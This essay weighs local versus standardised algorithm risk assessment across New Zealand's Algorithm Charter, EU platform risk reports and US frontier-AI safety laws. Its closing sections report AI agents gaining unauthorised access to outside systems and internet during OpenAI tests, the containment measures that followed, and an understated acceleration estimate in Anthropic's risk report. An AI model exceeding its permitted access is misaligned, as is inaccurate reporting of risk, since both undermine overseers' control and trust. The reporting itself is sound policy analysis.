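Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistics office, launched the Algorithm Charter in July 2020. Agencies that sign it promise to explain how algorithms inform their decisions, embed Māori perspectives, consult the people affected, manage bias in their data, have their algorithms peer reviewed and keep humans in charge. The charter has no penalties, and nobody monitors whether signatories comply. By late 2021, 27 agencies had signed, including the biggest users of data.

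The charter included a simple risk matrix that rated risks as low, medium or high. Each agency decided everything else for itself, including which tests to run and how much bias to accept.

The consultancy Taylor Fry interviewed 14 agencies likely to have high-risk algorithms and ten outside experts for data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), and sent questionnaires to other agencies. Interviews lasted about an hour, and the reviewers relied on what people told them and on documents. The review is good evidence of what agencies found difficult, but it did not cover outcomes for the public, so it is poor evidence of whether anyone was better protected.

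Most signatories had changed something. Some set up ethics committees or hired staff, and some put lists of their algorithms online, which the reviewers thought most of them wouldn't have done without the charter. But agencies mainly listed their algorithms and rated the risks. Few had started on the harder commitments, such as measuring bias.

Agencies had mostly worked alone and didn't know how others were meeting the same commitments. Several suspected that someone else had a better approach. Working alone also takes more staff time. If 27 agencies each spend 40 working days writing a method, the total is 1,080 days, or about five person-years. If one team spends 100 days on a shared method and each agency spends five days adapting it, the total is 235 days.

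Many agencies also struggled to decide what counted as an algorithm, because the charter doesn't define the word. Some had hundreds of processes to sort through. They weren't sure whether to include simple business rules, tools that only save staff time, or models that inform funding policy. The reviewers still recommended adding more examples rather than a formal definition, because a formal definition could accidentally exclude a harmful system. New York's hiring law has the opposite problem, because employers can use its precise definition to decide that their tools need no audit.

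Most agencies found the risk matrix too simple for their circumstances, and the most sophisticated users of algorithms were the least likely to find it useful. The matrix counted only direct effects on people, so it could underrate an algorithm that shaped social policy or affected wildlife. Some agencies used their own tools instead.

Some also thought the matrix was easy to game because agencies rated themselves. When agencies shared case studies, some concluded that another agency had underestimated the risk of one of its key algorithms. This is the kind of mistake supporters of a uniform mandate expect, but a single reported case doesn't show how often agencies underestimate their own risks.

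The reviewers concluded that no two agencies were exactly alike and that the charter needed some tailoring, but the agencies wanted less freedom than they had. Most were unclear about what good practice looked like, and many wanted examples, expert help and somebody to oversee the charter. A caseworker may know which claimants apply only on their good days, but measuring the resulting bias takes different expertise, which some agencies couldn't find.

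### Where tailoring worked

The best local work in New Zealand does fit its setting. *Unified Guidance Is All You Need* (Bocacao, 2026), a thesis on the government's AI guidance, describes two good examples. The first comes from the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits and so resembles the agency with the claims model. Its standard for automated decisions is stricter than the charter. The charter requires signatories to manage bias, but the ministry's staff must remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level. They must also check whether automation makes fraud easier, and only a human can review a disputed automated decision.

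The second comes from Health New Zealand, which runs the public hospitals. Its framework begins with whether the medical problem is well understood and whether there is enough good data to build a model. It also covers patients' trust, the needs of the clinicians who will use the system, and patients' right to decide who, or what, makes decisions about them. A government-wide form probably wouldn't cover that right, because people usually can't choose who processes their tax return.

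Both organisations are large and experienced with data, so a small agency couldn't easily do the same. New Zealand's social security law also requires the ministry's automated systems to comply with an approved standard. One of the best examples of local design therefore comes from an agency that was legally required to have a standard. Health New Zealand has not signed the charter, and neither have the Treasury, the central bank or the customs service, so whether an agency has signed is a poor guide to how carefully it assesses its systems.

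Local documents can also go out of date. The ministry hasn't updated its technical guide for building models since October 2021, and the guide doesn't cover generative AI, according to *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, part of a white paper from Victoria University of Wellington. Canada completed four reviews of its central directive over roughly the same period. This counts against the argument that local assessments will keep up with technology better than central ones.

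### A common questionnaire that agencies can ignore

The government was slow to act on the review. It still had no action plan nine months after the review was finished, according to *Government's algorithm charter 'okay, could do better'* (2022), a report by the public broadcaster RNZ. The government then promised shared tools and a network for signatories in a plan included in Open Government Partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use*. Stats NZ released the main tool, an algorithm impact assessment, in December 2023, two years after the review.

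data.govt.nz's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* (2023) replaces the risk matrix with a short initial test. Staff consider whether the algorithm is likely to have a "material impact", meaning it could harm people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. If they answer "yes" or "unsure" to any question, they should complete a 12-section questionnaire and write a report for the people deciding whether to use the algorithm. This treats uncertainty better than Canada's tool, where not knowing can lower the score.

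The result of the test also depends on how an agency will use the software. A tool that turns handwriting into text for an archive doesn't need the full assessment, but it might if the agency uses it to read application forms, because misreading some people's handwriting could affect their chances. The guide's examples of a material impact include a model that scores people to help decide whether they are eligible for benefits, so the claims model would qualify.

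There is no score or pass mark, and agencies are "free to adopt these documents - or aspects of them". A 2020 law lets lead agencies such as Stats NZ set binding standards for the rest of the public service, but Bocacao found that none of the government's guidance on data, algorithms or AI relies on that power.

Stats NZ knew of no agency that had published a completed assessment by June 2025, according to the *Results Report* (2025) of the Open Government Partnership, an international body that tracks governments' promises on transparency. The Victoria University white paper found none either. It reports that agencies introducing AI tools had carried out only privacy assessments, and that nobody had announced a review of the questionnaire to find out why.

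The number of systems in use makes this more striking. In the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, 59 organisations reported 545 uses of AI, of which 167 were already operating. Most were meant to help government employees, and many probably don't need a full assessment. But even if only 5% of the operating systems needed one, there should be about eight assessments.

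Agencies may have completed assessments without publishing them. They have released some documents about their algorithms in response to information requests, and Bocacao reports that the defence force is building the questionnaire into its procedures. So the public can't see any assessments, but it is unclear how many exist.

Canadian departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024. They are required to do the assessment and publish it, and New Zealand's agencies have neither duty, so Canada's uniform tool may not explain the difference. If New Zealand required agencies to publish assessments of their own design, it might have dozens by now. Its experience is strong evidence against making assessment voluntary, but much weaker evidence against letting agencies design their own. A law that makes assessment compulsory and public but leaves the method open is a better test of local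 design.

### Online platforms and their own scales

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. They must consider how severe and how probable each risk is, but the Act doesn't supply a scale.

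Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first reports in late 2024. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compared social media companies' methods. Google had no numbered scale for severity. Snapchat had three levels, Pinterest had four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X had five. A severity of 3 is therefore the worst rating at Snapchat but the middle rating at TikTok.

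The companies also measure different things, so converting their scales wouldn't make their assessments comparable. X bases severity on how many people a harm affects, how serious it is and whether anyone can undo it. Google leaves out how serious the harm is. Meta and TikTok include which groups of people it affects. The companies also assess probability differently. TikTok considers how often a problem occurred in the past, while Meta and Snapchat consider only how likely it is.

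The ratings for illegal content show what a reader can learn from this:

| Risk | Rating before safeguards | Rating after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 |
| Facebook: hate speech | 4 | 2 |
| Facebook: copyright and similar violations | 2 | 2 |
| Instagram: child sexual abuse material | 4 | 2 |
| Instagram: hate speech | 4 | 2 |
| Instagram: copyright and similar violations | 2 | 1 |
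| Pinterest: illegal content | Medium | Low |

Meta uses one method for Facebook and Instagram, so a reader can at least compare the two. But nobody can tell whether Pinterest's "low" is better or worse than Facebook's 2. Even within Facebook the final ratings aren't very informative, because child abuse material and pirated films both end up at 2. An EU official deciding where to look would have to start again with the evidence behind the ratings.

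The reports contain little of that evidence. According to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) and a related commentary, companies in the first round were not specific about the data, metrics and methods they used, and said too little about how the design of their services contributes to risk. The institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, also points out that outsiders still lack the data to check the companies' conclusions. *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024) noted that readers also had trouble with redactions and differing formats.

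Some of this was predictable from the companies' incentives. *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, looked for evidence on how platforms handle terrorist content and found "some grains of information" but not much more. The companies' reports are compliance documents in which they try to show that they are doing their best. The outside auditors check whether a company has the right processes and policies, which is very close to the ritual checking that Michael Power described.

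Letting a company choose its own assessment method also lets it define the problem. In its report, X described many of the harms on its service as extensions of offline risks and said that "bad actors may stay a step ahead". Any platform faces that problem, but the Act covers risks that come from a service's design. A company that attributes harm mainly to malicious users has less reason to examine its own recommendation algorithm.

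Letting companies choose their own methods brought some benefits. Meta added a category for deceptive and misleading content, including fraud, which the Act doesn't list separately. LinkedIn, TikTok and X described plans for handling emergencies. Several companies and civil society groups raised the treatment of public figures and the spread of false information after disasters, and the European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators, included both in its first overview of systemic risks. So regulators can learn from free-form reports about risks that the law doesn't list.

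The Board published its overview in November 2025. UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025), a notice from Poland's communications regulator, describes the overview as presenting effective measures against the risks. Watolla disagrees, finding that the Board listed the measures without evaluating how well they work, and never established which risks were most common or how they varied between countries. Watolla's criticism that the Board summarised when it should have analysed seems fair, but the Board would have struggled to rank risks from reports that use different scales for different quantities.

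Supporters of local design could reply that the method needs time, since companies can learn from each other's reports, but the early evidence isn't encouraging. *From First to Second Iteration*, by Liberties and EPD, two groups that campaign for civil liberties and democracy, compared the first reports with those from November 2025 and found no substantive change in how companies assess risks to elections and public debate. Politics may be part of the reason. *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) describes growing tension between EU regulators and American platforms when the second reports came out, and a company in that position is unlikely to volunteer that its service could distort an election.

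### The same platforms with a common template

The same companies have to publish transparency reports on how they moderate content, and the EU has standardised these. The first reports varied as much as the risk assessments do. In November 2024 the Commission adopted a template that fixes the categories, reporting periods and file format, and companies had to start collecting data for it in July 2025. They now report, among other things, how many notices they received, how many items they removed, how often their automated systems made mistakes and how many moderators they employ for each EU language.

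A researcher can compare these figures in a spreadsheet. It is much easier to see there that a platform has few moderators for a particular language than to find that fact in a risk assessment of several hundred pages.

Numbers reported on the same template can mislead. Suppose one platform removes two million hateful posts in six months and another of the same size removes one million. The first may have twice as much hate speech, or it may search for it more thoroughly. Readers can't tell which from the template, because the posts that moderators missed are much harder to count than the ones they removed.

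A template for risk assessments could require some common measurements while leaving the rest of the analysis open. For example, every platform could take a random sample of 10,000 views each month, have trained reviewers check the posts, and report how many of those views were of illegal content. Because the method would be the same, a figure of 20 views on one platform could be compared with five on another. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has made a similar call for consistent and reliable metrics. Each company could still write freely about risks that a sample can't capture, such as the effect of its recommendations on teenagers.

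Open Terms Archive (2025), an outside project that tracks changes to the documents of online services, now collects all the risk assessments in one dataset. This should make it much easier to see whether a company quietly drops a risk from one year to the next, but it can't make two companies' ratings comparable.

### AI developers' own safety frameworks

Companies that develop the most capable AI models have an even stronger claim to local knowledge, since they know what a model can do months before anyone else. Several have published safety frameworks since 2023. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will apply once a model has those capabilities. The company sets the thresholds, chooses the tests and decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

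American states have started to make these frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have a framework and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* by the financial news site The Paypers (November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

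None of these laws prescribes a common test. California's law lists the subjects that a company's framework must cover, such as how the company sets its thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft, but the company decides what to write about each. This is the same level of prescription as the EU's six headings for a rights assessment. Like the management-based rules for meat plants, the law requires a plan and lets the company set the limits.

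The laws also give developers a reason to make vague promises. A developer that promises to test every model for eight weeks breaks the law if it stops after six, while one that promises "appropriate testing" can stop whenever it likes. The penalties are small: New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the threshold. Still, employees, journalists and prosecutors can compare a published promise with the company's conduct, and a firm whose promises are noticeably vaguer than its competitors' may have to explain why.

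### How candid the developers are

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety policy that includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold applies whether the company has observed such a speed-up or only expects one. A government form from a few years ago would probably not have covered this risk, so the policy supports the claim that developers can spot new dangers early.

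METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review in November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

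Anthropic deserves some credit, since it gave a critic access to its data and the critic published an unwelcome conclusion. New Zealand's agencies and the EU's platforms have offered outsiders much less. The understatement may not have been deliberate, because there is no agreed way to measure how much AI speeds up research. But anyone who relied on the August report would have been misinformed for about three months, on a subject where the company says speed matters. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but the public now has to trust METR's judgement as it previously had to trust the company's.

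The case also shows that an outside check requires the underlying data and the expertise to analyse it. METR had both, so it could find the understatement without a prescribed form. A standard questionnaire won't help a ministry much if it can't get the data, and a ministry that has the data but no experts may not be able to use it.

### How fast the developers revise their rules

OpenAI gives the best evidence on speed. After some of its AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems during a test in July 2026, the company announced on 18 August that it would pause some of its training for two weeks. It also planned to change its safety rules, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October, it again paused work, on training and evaluating its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

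According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

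OpenAI changed its rules about four months after the first incident. Regulators rarely move that fast. New Zealand took two years to replace a matrix that most agencies found too simple, and US bank regulators chose to retire their cybersecurity tool rather than update it. A state that had written detailed containment rules into law would probably still have been consulting on amendments in November.

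However, the company made these changes in response to incidents, and the second incident happened after it had decided to rewrite its rules. Speed helps a company learn from a failure, but it doesn't show that the company would have found the weakness beforehand.

A company that can tighten its rules in four months can loosen them just as quickly, for example when a competitor is about to release a better model. California limits this by requiring developers to publish any significant change to a framework within 30 days, along with the reasons for it. Outsiders can then at least compare the old version with the new one.

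Illinois's auditors will face a harder problem in 2028 if their main job is to check whether each developer followed its own framework. A developer with strict rules could fail the audit while one with lax rules passes, even if the first developer's models are safer. Banking regulators faced a similar problem when banks wrote their own risk models, and eventually set a floor. Illinois could do something similar without prescribing a whole assessment. Auditors could run the same few tests on every developer's models and publish the results alongside the developer's own.
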